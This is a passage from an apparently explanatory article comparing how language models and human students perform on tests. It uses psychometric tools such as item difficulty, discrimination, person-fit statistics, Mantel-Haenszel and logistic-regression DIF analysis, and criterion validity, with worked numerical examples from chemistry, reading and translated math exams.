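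*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) goes further and calls invariance "both trivial and irrelevant" as a measure of how well models simulate people, because human samples from different populations often fail the same tests. It is indeed unreasonable to demand a perfect fit from a model, since even the British sample fitted the HEXACO-60 only moderately. But when two human populations fail, psychologists can't validly compare their averages either, and the same applies when a model fails. The failures also differ in degree. A CFI of 0.75 is a poor fit, while correlations above 1 mean that there was no usable solution.

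A population of many models is the most relevant one for studying how deployed systems differ, and Meyer and colleagues found mostly bias in it. But their sample had only 56 models, including several sizes from the same family, which share much of their training. A psychologist would hesitate to estimate the loadings of a 300-item questionnaire from 56 volunteers, many of them related, and there are not many more models to test.

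## Whether the same exam questions are hard for people and models

Researchers can compare a single model with people across hundreds of exam questions, because thousands of questions have been published and, for many of them, the exam board has also published how students did. Estimating the loadings of a 300-item questionnaire, by contrast, requires many models, and there may be too few.

Researchers can check whether the questions that are hard for people are also hard for models, and whether the questions that separate strong students from weak ones also separate strong models from weak ones. With enough test-takers, they can also check whether questions that people tend to get both right or both wrong show the same pattern among models. They can make all of these comparisons without deciding what counts as understanding.

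If a pupil can work out 5⅓ − 2¾, her teacher will assume that she can also work out ¾ − ¼, because hardly any pupil can do the harder sum and not the easier one. A few exam questions at each level of difficulty can therefore show roughly what a pupil can do. If models and pupils find different questions hard, a model's correct answer to a question most pupils get wrong doesn't show that it can answer the ones they find easy.

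### The order of difficulty

In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank tested 18 openly available models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 1,053 four-option questions. Of these, 549 came from an American national assessment of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12, and covered reading, US history and economics. The other 504 came from Cambridge reading tests for people learning English, at four levels from B1 (intermediate) to C2 (the most advanced).

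The share of students who answer a question correctly shows how easy it is for them. A model's single right or wrong answer gives much less information about difficulty, so the researchers used the probability that the model assigned to the correct option, averaged over four orders of the options. They then correlated this probability with the share of students who were right. The correlation should be high if the same questions are hard for students and the model.

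The larger models put nearly all their probability on one option, whereas students' answers are more spread out. To correct for this, the researchers used temperature scaling, which changes a model's probabilities p into new ones q:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 moves some probability from the most likely option to the others. For example, if a model gives one option 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each, a temperature of 3 changes these to about 0.60 and 0.13 each. The researchers chose the temperature that brought each model closest to the students on each set of questions. They used the same questions to choose the temperature and to judge the result, so their figures describe the best case.

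After temperature scaling, larger models' probabilities resembled students' answers more than smaller models' did. But one temperature applies to a whole set of questions, so it mainly corrects the model's general overconfidence. A simple baseline gives the right option the same probability on every question and divides the rest equally among the wrong options. Only a few very large models were significantly closer to the students than this baseline, and only on the B1 questions. By this measure, most models gave no useful information about which questions students found hard or which wrong options tempted them.

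The correlations with difficulty were also highest on the B1 questions, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 across the models. Even a correlation of 0.56 leaves about 69 per cent of the variation in students' success unexplained. On the American tests, most of the significant correlations were in reading and grade 8 history, and they varied a lot from grade to grade. In grade 4 history, some models were significantly *more* confident of the right answer on questions that were harder for pupils. Neither the size of a model nor its developer made a clear difference.

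A model's confidence is only an indirect measure of difficulty. Repeated attempts at the same exam give actual success rates, and Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, published such rates for a high school chemistry test. A total of 931 students took the test, and six chatbots, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, each took it 20 times. The students averaged about 71 per cent and the chatbots about 76 per cent. Some of the individual questions look very different:

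| Question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 8 | 97% | 99% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |

Across all 22 questions, the students' and chatbots' success rates have a correlation of about −0.07, so a question's difficulty for the students barely predicts its difficulty for the chatbots. With so few questions, the true correlation for tests like this could still be moderately positive or negative. Some questions used figures, which the chatbots received in a PDF, so some of their mistakes may come from misreading a figure.

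Agreement is sometimes much stronger. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which GPT-3.5's answers gave nearly the same order of question difficulty as people's answers, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But the difficulty values from GPT-3.5's answers were typically off by 1.90, on a scale where the questions ran from −2 to 2. Agreement therefore has to be checked for each test, in both the order of the questions and their level of difficulty.

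If questions rank differently in difficulty for a model than for people, that doesn't show that the model understands less. A question may be hard for students because it takes many steps or depends on a fact they learned two years ago, and neither necessarily makes it hard for a model. But the difference does affect how much an examiner can infer about the questions she didn't ask.

### Predicting what students will find hard

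Researchers also ask models to estimate how hard a question is for students, which is a different task from answering it. A good teacher can predict her pupils' mistakes without making them, and someone who knows a subject well may have forgotten what beginners find hard.

Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, tested this with 1,031 questions from the ENEM, Brazil's national high school exam. Ten models rated each question from 1 to 10, and the researchers converted the official difficulty b to the same scale:

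D = 1 + 9 × (b + 3)/6

A question of average difficulty, with b = 0, gets 5.5. The best models ranked the questions by difficulty moderately well, but the models systematically underestimated how hard they were. These errors are separate, since a model that rated every question exactly two points too low would still rank them perfectly. The models did worse on questions with figures or tables, which they received as written descriptions. Mentioning students from a particular country in the prompt changed the ratings only slightly and inconsistently.

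These errors matter to anyone who wants a model to write exams, but they are weak evidence that the models answer questions in an unusual way, because people are not especially good at judging difficulty either. Zhou and colleagues note that experts' ratings agree only moderately with students' results.

Zhou and colleagues had models imitate students. They used 15 fraction subtraction problems that 536 middle school pupils had answered, and asked each model to produce 536 sets of answers. When the prompt asked only for a typical student's answers, the problem difficulties calculated from the answers of Gemini 3.0 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, had a rank correlation of 0.24 with those for the real pupils. The researchers then told the model which of five skills, such as borrowing from the whole number, each imaginary pupil had mastered. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the combinations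 of skills were random, and to 0.90 when they occurred in the same proportions as among the real pupils.

This was the best result among eight model set-ups. It suggests that Gemini can work out which skills each problem needs and what happens when a pupil lacks one, which is useful for a tutor to know. But much of the variation came from the descriptions, as with models that answered personality questionnaires in character, so the result doesn't show that the problems pupils find hard are also hard for Gemini.

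### Which questions separate strong from weak

Equally difficult questions can differ in discrimination, which exam boards often measure as the correlation between answering the question correctly and the total exam score.

In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 42 models against the published discrimination values of 793 Cambridge reading questions. In one method, a model saw the passage, question, options and correct answer, and predicted the discrimination value. In the other, the models answered the questions themselves, and the researchers calculated each question's discrimination from the results as if the models were a class of students.

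The researchers ran each model with four prompts, one plain and three telling it to act as a candidate of low, medium or high proficiency. This gave 168 combinations of model and prompt. The table shows rank correlations with the students' values, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The researchers compared questions only with others at the same level of English.

| Method | Rank correlation |
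|---|---|
| Prediction, median of 168 combinations | 0.012 |
| Prediction, best of 168 combinations | 0.172 |
| Calculated from the models' own answers | 0.231 |

Only 13 of the 168 sets of predictions were reliably better than chance, and the best figure probably overstates the method's accuracy because it is the highest of so many. Giving the models a few examples with their true values didn't help with this ranking. With four examples, GPT-5.5's correlation across all levels rose from 0.129 to 0.263, but within levels it fell from 0.103 to 0.038. The examples mostly taught it the typical value at each level, which drops from 0.414 at B1 to 0.239 at C2.

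The models' own answers did better, at 0.231, but that is still low. Most of that agreement came from real differences between the models. Telling a model to act as a weak candidate did not reliably make it answer like one.

Chen and colleagues could not reproduce the students' statistic exactly, because the original test forms and individual answers were unavailable. They also had to set a question's value to zero if all test-takers in the pool got it right or all got it wrong. Both problems could hide some agreement. Still, the correlation is so low that it gives little reason to expect questions chosen by exam boards for discriminating well among students to be the best ones for telling models apart.

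### Which abilities go together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the subjects differ. Psychologists call this pattern a positive manifold and often summarise it with a single general factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive like capabilities in large language models* reports the same pattern among 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics.

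The resemblance is real but is weak evidence that the general factor has the same source in people and models. Models differ enormously in size and amount of training text, and more of either tends to improve performance on almost everything. That alone could produce a general factor among models, whereas pupils in the same class differ in other ways.

Studies of benchmarks can include far more models than the questionnaire studies did. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, applied confirmatory factor analysis to the scores of more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They warn that such scores contain substantial measurement noise. But these analyses include no people, so they cannot show whether exam questions form the same groups for people and models.

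A study that did compare the two would need a stricter standard than psychologists normally use. They usually call two factors a fair match if Tucker's φ is at least 0.85, but Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that random solutions can exceed that on some questionnaires.

In the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, every question has the same discrimination. If question 6 has a lower difficulty than question 16, then everyone has a better chance on question 6, whatever their ability. In the chemistry results, the students did much better on question 6 and the chatbots did much better on question 16, so no single pair of difficulties can fit both groups. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024), which analyses people and question-answering programs together, calls a single scale of skill and difficulty limiting for this kind of comparison and uses statistical models with several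 skills instead. These allow a chatbot to be strong in one skill and weak in another, as long as the researchers can say what the skills are.

### Unlikely patterns of answers

The same idea can show whether an individual test-taker resembles the people who supplied the difficulties. Psychometricians call this person fit. Suppose that four questions get harder in order, and that two test-takers each answer two of them correctly:

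| Question | Chance of success at this ability | Test-taker A | Test-taker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | right | wrong |
| 2 | 0.7 | right | wrong |
| 3 | 0.3 | wrong | right |
| 4 | 0.1 | wrong | right |

In the Rasch model, the total score determines the estimate of ability, so A and B get the same one. But A's pattern has a probability of 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.40, and B's has a probability of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.0009. A common measure of the surprise is the outfit statistic, which is the average over all questions of

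(x − P)² / (P(1 − P))

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the chance of success. The average should be around 1 for someone whose answers follow the model. Test-taker A gets 0.27, slightly more orderly than expected, and B gets 5.67. For B's failure on the easiest question, the formula gives 0.81/0.09, or 9, which adds 2.25 to the average over the four questions.

Sorenson and Hanson (2024), in *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams*, used this kind of analysis to look for ChatGPT's answers among those of students on 20 university chemistry exams. ChatGPT's average score, estimated ability and ordinary outfit statistic were not enough to identify it. It stood out much more clearly when they fixed the ability scale on questions with high success rates and then refitted the results. On most of the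 exams, a threshold that caught every ChatGPT attempt wrongly flagged fewer than 10 per cent of students.

According to Florida State University (FSU), where Hanson worked on the study, ChatGPT sometimes got every easier question wrong and every hard question right, like test-taker B. The university also calls the detection almost 100 per cent accurate, which is an overstatement, because a false alarm rate just under 10 per cent could flag 19 students in a class of 200 where nobody had cheated. Some people's answers are evidently as strange as ChatGPT's, so an unusual pattern is more useful for interpreting a score than for identifying who produced it.

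As with the personality questionnaires, Cronbach's alpha can be similar for people and models even when their answers differ. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares people with model personas on a questionnaire about their skill with mobile devices. Alpha was 0.938 for people and 0.937 for the personas, but people chose the lowest category for 13.66 per cent of their answers, while the personas chose it for only 0.30 per cent. The personas' answers were consistent with one another but represented almost nobody who can't use a phone well.

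Testing specialists have often attributed odd patterns in test results to a fault in the test-taker. Maddox and Zumbo (2026) contrast this with an approach Cronbach first proposed in 1946, which is to look for an unintended interaction between the test-taker and the test's design, content or administration. Cronbach's approach is also a sensible way to interpret a chatbot's results. If a chatbot fails an easy chemistry question because it can't make out a diagram, the result is better evidence of how well it reads images than of how much chemistry it knows.

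Person fit also becomes less informative as models improve. A model that answers everything correctly leaves no pattern of mistakes to examine, and its perfect score fits the human scale regardless of how it found the answers. The method is most useful for middling scores, where equal totals can reflect very different sets of abilities.

A total score can mislead anyone who uses it to predict success on particular questions. The chatbots got question 6 wrong more than half the time, although 92 per cent of students answered it correctly. A chemistry teacher who chooses a chatbot as a tutor because it scored a little higher than her class should therefore check its answers to the kinds of question her pupils will ask, including the easy ones.

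## Items that favour people or models of equal overall score

A gap between students and chatbots on one chemistry question is evidence of differential item functioning (DIF) only if it remains among test-takers who did equally well on the rest of the test. In such comparisons, people are the reference group and chatbots are the focal group.

### Matching test-takers by score

The oldest of the standard methods is the Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which Mantel and Haenszel introduced in 1959 for medical statistics. The analyst sorts test-takers into strata, or bands, by their score, compares the two groups within each stratum, and combines the results. In this invented example, 200 students and 100 chatbots have answered the question under study:

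| Score on the other questions | Students right | Students wrong | Chatbots right | Chatbots wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 54 | 2 | 8 |
| Middle | 48 | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| High | 27 | 3 | 56 | 14 |

Overall, 66 per cent of the chatbots and 55.5 per cent of the students answer correctly. But the students do better in every stratum, by 40 per cent to 20, 60 to 40 and 90 to 80. The chatbots lead overall only because most of them are in the high stratum.

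The common odds ratio summarises the three comparisons. In stratum k, let Aₖ and Bₖ be the numbers of students who are right and wrong, Cₖ and Dₖ the same numbers for chatbots, and Nₖ the total. Then

α = Σ(AₖDₖ/Nₖ) / Σ(BₖCₖ/Nₖ)

Each stratum has 100 test-takers, so the numerator is 2.88 + 5.76 + 3.78 = 12.42, the denominator is 1.08 + 2.56 + 1.68 = 5.32, and α is about 2.33. At equal scores, the students' odds of answering the item correctly are about 2.33 times the chatbots'. A value of 1 would mean no DIF, and a value below 1 would mean the item favours the chatbots.

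The Mantel-Haenszel test then checks whether chance could explain the result. If group made no difference, we would expect 103.9 right answers from the students across the three strata, but they gave 111. This excess gives a statistic of 4.78, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level.

With thousands of test-takers, even a trivial difference is significant, so analysts also look at its size. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts α to another scale:

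Δ = −2.35 ln(α)

An absolute Δ below 1 is negligible (category A), from 1 up to 1.5 is moderate (B), and 1.5 or more is large (C). *Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (Cichrová, Hladká and Martinková, 2026) translates these limits into probabilities. If members of the reference group have a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly, equally able members of the focal group have about a 39 per cent chance when Δ is −1 and about 35 per cent when it is −1.5. The invented question has a Δ of −1.99, so it is in category C.

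### When the gap depends on ability

A single odds ratio works well if the gap is about the same at every level of ability, which is called uniform DIF. In non-uniform DIF, the gap changes with ability and may even reverse. Logistic regression can detect both kinds. It models the log odds of a right answer as

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

where R is the test-taker's score on the other questions, and G is 0 for a person and 1 for a chatbot. The coefficient β₂ represents uniform DIF, and β₃ allows the gap to vary with the score. The table shows chances of success when β₀ is 0, β₁ is 1 and R is measured from the average score. For uniform DIF, β₂ is −1 and β₃ is 0. For non-uniform DIF, β₂ is 0 and β₃ is 1.

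| R | Students | Chatbots, uniform DIF | Chatbots, non-uniform DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 27% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 88% |

In the last column, chatbots do worse than students among weak test-takers and better among strong ones. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure could miss this because the opposite gaps would largely cancel out.

The analyst fits the equation three times, first with the score alone, then with G added, then with RG added. A significant improvement from adding G indicates uniform DIF, and one from adding RG indicates non-uniform DIF. The effect size is the total increase in R², a measure of how well the equation predicts the answers.

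A common rule ignores increases below 0.035. Cichrová and colleagues tested it on simulated data with known amounts of DIF and found its limits much too high. With limits of 0.035 and 0.07, the method correctly classified only 27 per cent of cases of uniform DIF as negligible, moderate or large. With limits of 0.010 and 0.021, it classified 63 per cent correctly. A question that passes this rule may therefore still have substantial DIF.

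### Six chatbots and two exams

Zeinfeld and colleagues, at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, applied both methods to the chemistry test and to 40 questions from the quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people had taken. The six chatbots were older and newer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each chatbot took each test 20 times in separate sessions, giving 120 sets of answers per test. The researchers then randomly reduced the larger group until there were ten people for every chatbot attempt.

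They matched people and chatbots by rest score, the number of right answers on all the other questions, and left out people whose scores no chatbot matched. They used up to four strata for the Mantel-Haenszel procedure. For logistic regression they used the 0.035 rule, but made this strict rule stricter by using McFadden's R², which usually gives smaller values than the version of R² for which other researchers derived the rule.

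| Method | Chemistry questions with DIF (of 22) | Entrance exam questions with DIF (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Mantel-Haenszel | 17 | 29 |
| Logistic regression | 10 | 10 |

The chatbots always answered chemistry question 20 correctly and only 55 per cent of students did, but neither method flagged it. This may be because, when no chatbot is wrong, the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio is zero and logistic regression has no finite estimate of the gap.

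Zeinfeld and colleagues made 50 placebo datasets for each test to find out how often the methods give false positives. In these, 60 randomly chosen people replaced the chatbots, so any DIF had to be due to chance. Logistic regression flagged nothing on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test, it flagged questions 5, 9 and 10 in at least 8 of the 50 datasets each.

These three questions had very low discrimination, with item-total correlations (here, correlations with the rest score) between 0.04 and 0.11. More than 90 per cent of students answered each question correctly, so a few wrong answers could have a large effect on the results. Zeinfeld and colleagues concluded that analysts should use logistic regression and keep only questions with an item-total correlation of at least 0.20 among people. This is a sensible precaution, though the evidence for it comes from three questions on one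 test.

They also rejected the Mantel-Haenszel procedure as too noisy, but their own placebo counts don't support this well. On the entrance exam, the procedure raised 67 false alarms in 2,000 checks, about 3 per cent, which is fewer than a significance test alone would produce at the 5 per cent level. On the chemistry test, it raised no more false alarms than logistic regression did. At the 3 per cent rate, a single analysis of the entrance exam would produce about one false alarm on average, so this kind of noise can't explain the 29 questions the procedure flagged when the chatbots took part.

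### Two tables with opposite labels

Zeinfeld and colleagues' other reason for distrusting the Mantel-Haenszel results is that they conflict with those from logistic regression. Both methods flagged the same 20 questions across the two exams, but in the published tables, every question that favours chatbots under one method disadvantages them under the other.

Someone most likely reversed the labels in the Mantel-Haenszel table. On question 15, 78.3 per cent of students and 36.5 per cent of chatbot attempts were right, yet the table lists the question as favouring chatbots. Matching can reverse a raw gap, as the invented example shows, when the group that does worse on the question is also weaker on the rest of the test. The chatbots were slightly stronger overall, so matching should not turn their 42-point deficit into an advantage.

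The other chemistry questions fit this explanation. The logistic regression labels agree with the raw success rates on all ten questions that method flagged, while the Mantel-Haenszel labels contradict the raw rates on all 17 that it flagged. The explanation is an inference from the published figures, but it could be checked by rerunning the analysis with the code the researchers have released.

If the Mantel-Haenszel labels are reversed, the two methods agree about the direction of DIF on every question they both flagged. Zeinfeld and colleagues would also have to withdraw questions 6 and 7 as examples of chatbots having an advantage over matched students despite lower raw scores, because that claim depends on the labels.

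### What made questions easier or harder for chatbots

Two chemistry experts examined the questions that logistic regression had flagged. One of them leads the team that analyses Israel's national chemistry examinations each year. The table summarises their explanations and uses the logistic regression results to show whether questions favoured people or models.

| Question | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Experts' explanation |
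|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56% | 87% | Chatbots avoided the misconception that table salt is made of atoms |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | They kept track of amounts and concentrations through several steps |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | They considered the mass of the whole system, not only of the metal |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | They applied the rules for oxidation states reliably |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | They had trouble with simplified diagrams of particles, or with linking labels to what they represent |
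| 7 | 97% | 67% | The same |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | They had to see that a stated volume applied only to gases, then do a long calculation |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | They had to see what "measured under the same conditions" implied, and could carry over an earlier mistake |

The number of steps alone can't explain the chatbots' trouble with questions 14 and 15, because question 16 also takes several steps and they did very well on it. The information that questions 14 and 15 leave unstated may matter more. Zeinfeld and colleagues offer no explanation for question 22, which 66 per cent of students answered correctly but chatbots got right in only 24 per cent of attempts.

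The experts also knew in advance which group each question favoured, and it is easier to explain a result after seeing it. Hope, Adamson and colleagues (2018), in *Using differential item functioning to evaluate potential bias*, analysed 2,773 questions from a British examination for doctors and found notable DIF by sex or ethnicity in eight. Ten clinicians reviewed the eight questions knowing only that some kind of DIF was present, and none could suggest a convincing cause for any of them. Some of the eight may have been false alarms, and the gaps in the chemistry test are far larger. Even so, the chemists' explanations would be more persuasive if the chemists had first predicted which group each question favoured, from a mixture of flagged and unflagged questions.

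### Wrong options that tempt only people

Examiners often write a wrong option based on a common misconception. For example, salt is a lattice of charged particles called ions, which separate when it dissolves. Someone who thinks that salt consists of atoms will expect the atoms to drift apart, and will prefer an option that describes this.

The misconception makes the question hard, and it also makes a right answer stronger evidence of understanding. Suppose that 95 per cent of the students who understand dissolving answer correctly. Of those who don't understand it, 70 per cent choose the tempting option and the other 30 per cent split evenly among the remaining three options, one of which is right. A student who doesn't understand then has a 10 per cent chance of being right, so a right answer multiplies the odds that a student understands by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5.

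A chatbot without the misconception isn't drawn to the wrong answer that matches it. If the chatbot doesn't understand dissolving and guesses blindly among the four options, it is right 25 per cent of the time, so a right answer multiplies the odds that it understands by only 3.8. Starting from even odds, a right answer raises the probability of understanding to about 90 per cent for the student and 79 per cent for the chatbot. The question tests whether the student has overcome a particular mistake, but for a chatbot that never makes that mistake, it is an ordinary and probably easy question about salt.

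This does not count against the chatbot as a tutor, since a tutor should not share the pupils' misconceptions. But it is one reason why a chatbot's success on a question that pupils find hard is weak evidence of how it will do on easier ones.

Other evidence suggests that models share some human misconceptions. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, found that when models choose a wrong option, they tend to choose one that commonly misleads students. This finding and Zeinfeld and colleagues' result can both be true, although Zeinfeld and colleagues see them as disagreeing. A chatbot that gets question 16 right 92 per cent of the time could still choose the students' favourite wrong option in the other 8 per cent. The published success rates don't show which wrong options the chatbots chose.

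Models also resemble people only partly in their wrong answers. Chen and colleagues compared how often models and people chose each wrong option in 502 reading questions, and found a correlation of 0.315. When they looked at which wrong options attract weak readers more than strong ones, the correlation fell to 0.086. An option that attracts weaker readers is therefore a poor guide to which models are weak.

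Contamination could produce the same results as freedom from misconceptions. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the newer chatbots may have seen some of the questions in training. A chatbot that has memorised the answer to question 17 will do better on it than students with the same rest score, and DIF analysis can't distinguish this from a better grasp of the conservation of mass.

### DIF that belongs in the test

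A large amount of DIF doesn't make a test faulty, because the difference may lie in something the test is supposed to measure. *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, which discusses the British medical examination that Hope and colleagues studied, gives the example of doctors who have worked on a lung ward. They will probably do better on questions about lungs than other doctors with the same overall score. This is DIF, but a general medicine examination should include questions about lungs.

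In that examination, about 52 per cent of the questions in the first part and 35 per cent in the second showed significant DIF between doctors trained in Britain and doctors trained elsewhere. Among British graduates, Hope and colleagues found significant DIF by sex or ethnicity in 217 of 5,546 comparisons, or about 4 per cent, even though they used a more lenient significance level. The two analyses cover different samples, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but a difference in training seems to matter much more than a difference in sex or ethnicity. The ways chatbots and pupils learned chemistry differ even more, so widespread DIF between them is not surprising.

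School tests show a similar pattern. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, analysed 42,180 English and mathematics questions for American pupils. They found that many of the words associated with differential item functioning (DIF) came from small topics the tests were meant to cover.

The chatbots' trouble with diagrams should therefore count against them if the test covers everything a competent chemistry student can do, but not if the examiner only wants to know whether they can balance equations.

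### How many test-takers are six chatbots?

The analysis treats each of the 120 sets of chatbot answers as if it came from a different test-taker. But 20 attempts by one chatbot share the same training and tend to repeat the same mistakes. Survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size in such cases as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of answers, m is the number from each source, and ρ is the correlation between answers from the same source. For 120 attempts, 20 from each chatbot, a correlation of 0.8 gives 120/16.2, or about 7 independent test-takers. With a correlation of 0.2 there would be 25. The true correlation is unknown and probably differs from question to question, but the usual significance tests make the evidence look stronger than it is.

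Repeated runs can also make one chatbot's quirk look like a property of chatbots in general. If five chatbots answer an item correctly 80 per cent of the time and a sixth always gets it wrong because it misreads a diagram, the combined rate falls from 80 to 67 per cent.

The placebo datasets don't address this problem, because each contained 60 separate people. A better placebo would consist of six students' answer sheets, each copied 20 times with small random changes. The method could flag many more questions there than the few it falsely flagged in the actual placebo datasets.

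The chatbots' scores also form two clusters, with older versions scoring low and newer versions scoring high. Comparing weak chatbots with weak students and strong chatbots with strong students therefore largely means comparing GPT-4o's generation with one set of students and GPT-5.2's with another. If the gap between chatbots and students differs between the clusters, logistic regression detects non-uniform DIF, although the cause may be a change in how companies built the chatbots. Seven of the ten entrance exam questions it flagged had non-uniform DIF. Zeinfeld and colleagues checked their method on the older chatbots alone, which removes one cluster but leaves only three models.

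Matching by rest score is also misleading when many questions have DIF. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, point out that leaving the question under study out of the score doesn't remove DIF from the remaining questions. Suppose a test has ten questions with diagrams and ten without. A student gets 6 of each right, for a total of 12. A chatbot that is poor at diagrams gets 3 of those right, so it needs 9 of the others to reach the same total. The analysis will then show the chatbot as worse than matched students on the questions with diagrams and better on the rest. Part of that advantage comes from the matching, because a chatbot that got 6 of the questions without diagrams right, like the student, would have scored 9 and been matched with weaker students.

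The chemistry results are relative to this test. They support the claim that diagrams were harder for these six chatbots than for students, relative to the other questions. They don't measure the chatbots' overall ability in chemistry, and a disadvantage that affected every question equally would not appear as DIF.

### Related uses of DIF

Zeinfeld and colleagues believe theirs was the first study to use DIF to analyse chatbots' test answers, and most related work addresses other questions. Chow, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing ChatGPT’s Capability for Multiple Choice Questions Using RaschOnline*, tested for DIF between men and women, not between people and ChatGPT. Their 300 students were simulated, with randomly assigned sexes, so the one question they flagged has DIF only by chance. Strugatski and Alexandron (2025), in *Applying IRT to Distinguish Between Human and Generative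 AI Responses*, use item response theory to identify whether a person or generative AI produced a set of answers.

*Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas* had four models answer a depression questionnaire in the roles of men and women. The answers showed differential item functioning (DIF) by gender, but the pattern differed from the one in human data, so the personas would have been a poor guide to which questions treat real men and women differently.

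*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses the Mantel-Haenszel procedure to compare groups of models on a safety benchmark. It has a stricter guard against false alarms, which matters when an analyst checks dozens of questions. It simulates 5,000 datasets without differential item functioning (DIF), records the largest statistic for any question in each dataset, and sets the cutoff at the value that only 5 per cent of these maxima exceed. A similar cutoff would suit comparisons of models with people, provided the simulation also reproduced the similarity among runs of the same chatbot.

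### The same models in another language

DIF can appear even when the test-takers are identical. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 openly available models the same questions in several languages. The questions came from MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, in 11 languages, and from Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in seven. The English version serves as the reference group and each translation as a focal group.

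The models may be worse overall in Swahili than in English, so the researchers had to separate a language's general difficulty from changes in particular questions. They chose the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank was most stable across languages as anchor items, and used these to put each language on the same scale as English. They then checked whether each remaining question became easier or harder than the anchors implied.

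| Test | Questions with DIF against English, average | Lowest and highest language |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34% and 63% |
| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21% and 69% |

Swahili had the most DIF on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu for the most on MGSM. Across both tests, the average change in difficulty was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a right answer, and about 38 points for questions with significant DIF.

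These percentages leave out the anchor items, which the researchers chose for their stability. On MGSM they tested 187 questions and used the other 63 as anchors. If none of the anchors had DIF, the share for the whole test would be 0.483 × 187/250, or about 36 per cent. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent across languages.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions transfer best between languages, because their order of difficulty changes least. But in their DIF analysis of Global MMLU, they found the highest share of affected questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, at 45 per cent, and the lowest in the humanities, at 24 per cent. The order of difficulty can stay fairly similar while the difficulty of individual questions changes a lot, so each question needs to be checked even when the correlation between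 languages is high.

Translated tests have the same problem when people take them. Dhar and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Allalouf, Hambleton and Sireci, which traced DIF in translated aptitude tests to changes in linguistic difficulty, format and cultural familiarity. Dhar and colleagues tested no people, so their results can't tell us whether translation affects models more than people. They do show that knowing how a small model handles each problem in English, and how much worse it is overall in Swahili, isn't enough to reliably predict which problems it will get wrong in Swahili.

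## Whether scores predict what a model does elsewhere

Predicting a model's answers in Swahili from its answers in English is a modest use of a test. Colleges justify admission tests by a much larger inference, from scores to later grades. Psychologists call an outside measure such as grades a criterion, and the degree to which scores agree with it criterion validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmarks for language models, explains a related idea, ecological validity, which concerns a test's relevance to real-world settings.

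The link between admission scores and grades is a correlation across students. Models earn no grades, so the natural criterion is their performance on the work people give them, such as writing a letter or advising on a dispute. Researchers can correlate test scores with that performance across different models or across different instructions to the same model, and the two methods can give opposite results.

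### Attitude questionnaires and behaviour

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models, from the small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model answered three questionnaires without playing a persona, then did a task that might show the same attitude.

| Questionnaire | Task | What the task score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (22 items) | Write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | How far the wording follows gender stereotypes |
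| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale (8 items) | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to a white or a black person | How much better off the areas suggested to white people are |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (30 items) | Advise on 227 moral dilemmas | How often the advice favours a value such as fairness or respect for authority |

There is evidence that people's test scores predict how they behave elsewhere. Jung and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which people with more sexist attitudes judged female job applicants more harshly and recommended them less often for management.

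The models' answers were moderately reliable. When the researchers reworded the items, most models were about as consistent as 144 Americans who answered both versions. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Gemma 3 1B changed every answer on the racism scale, as would happen if it chose options by their position. The same response bias also distorts personality questionnaires.

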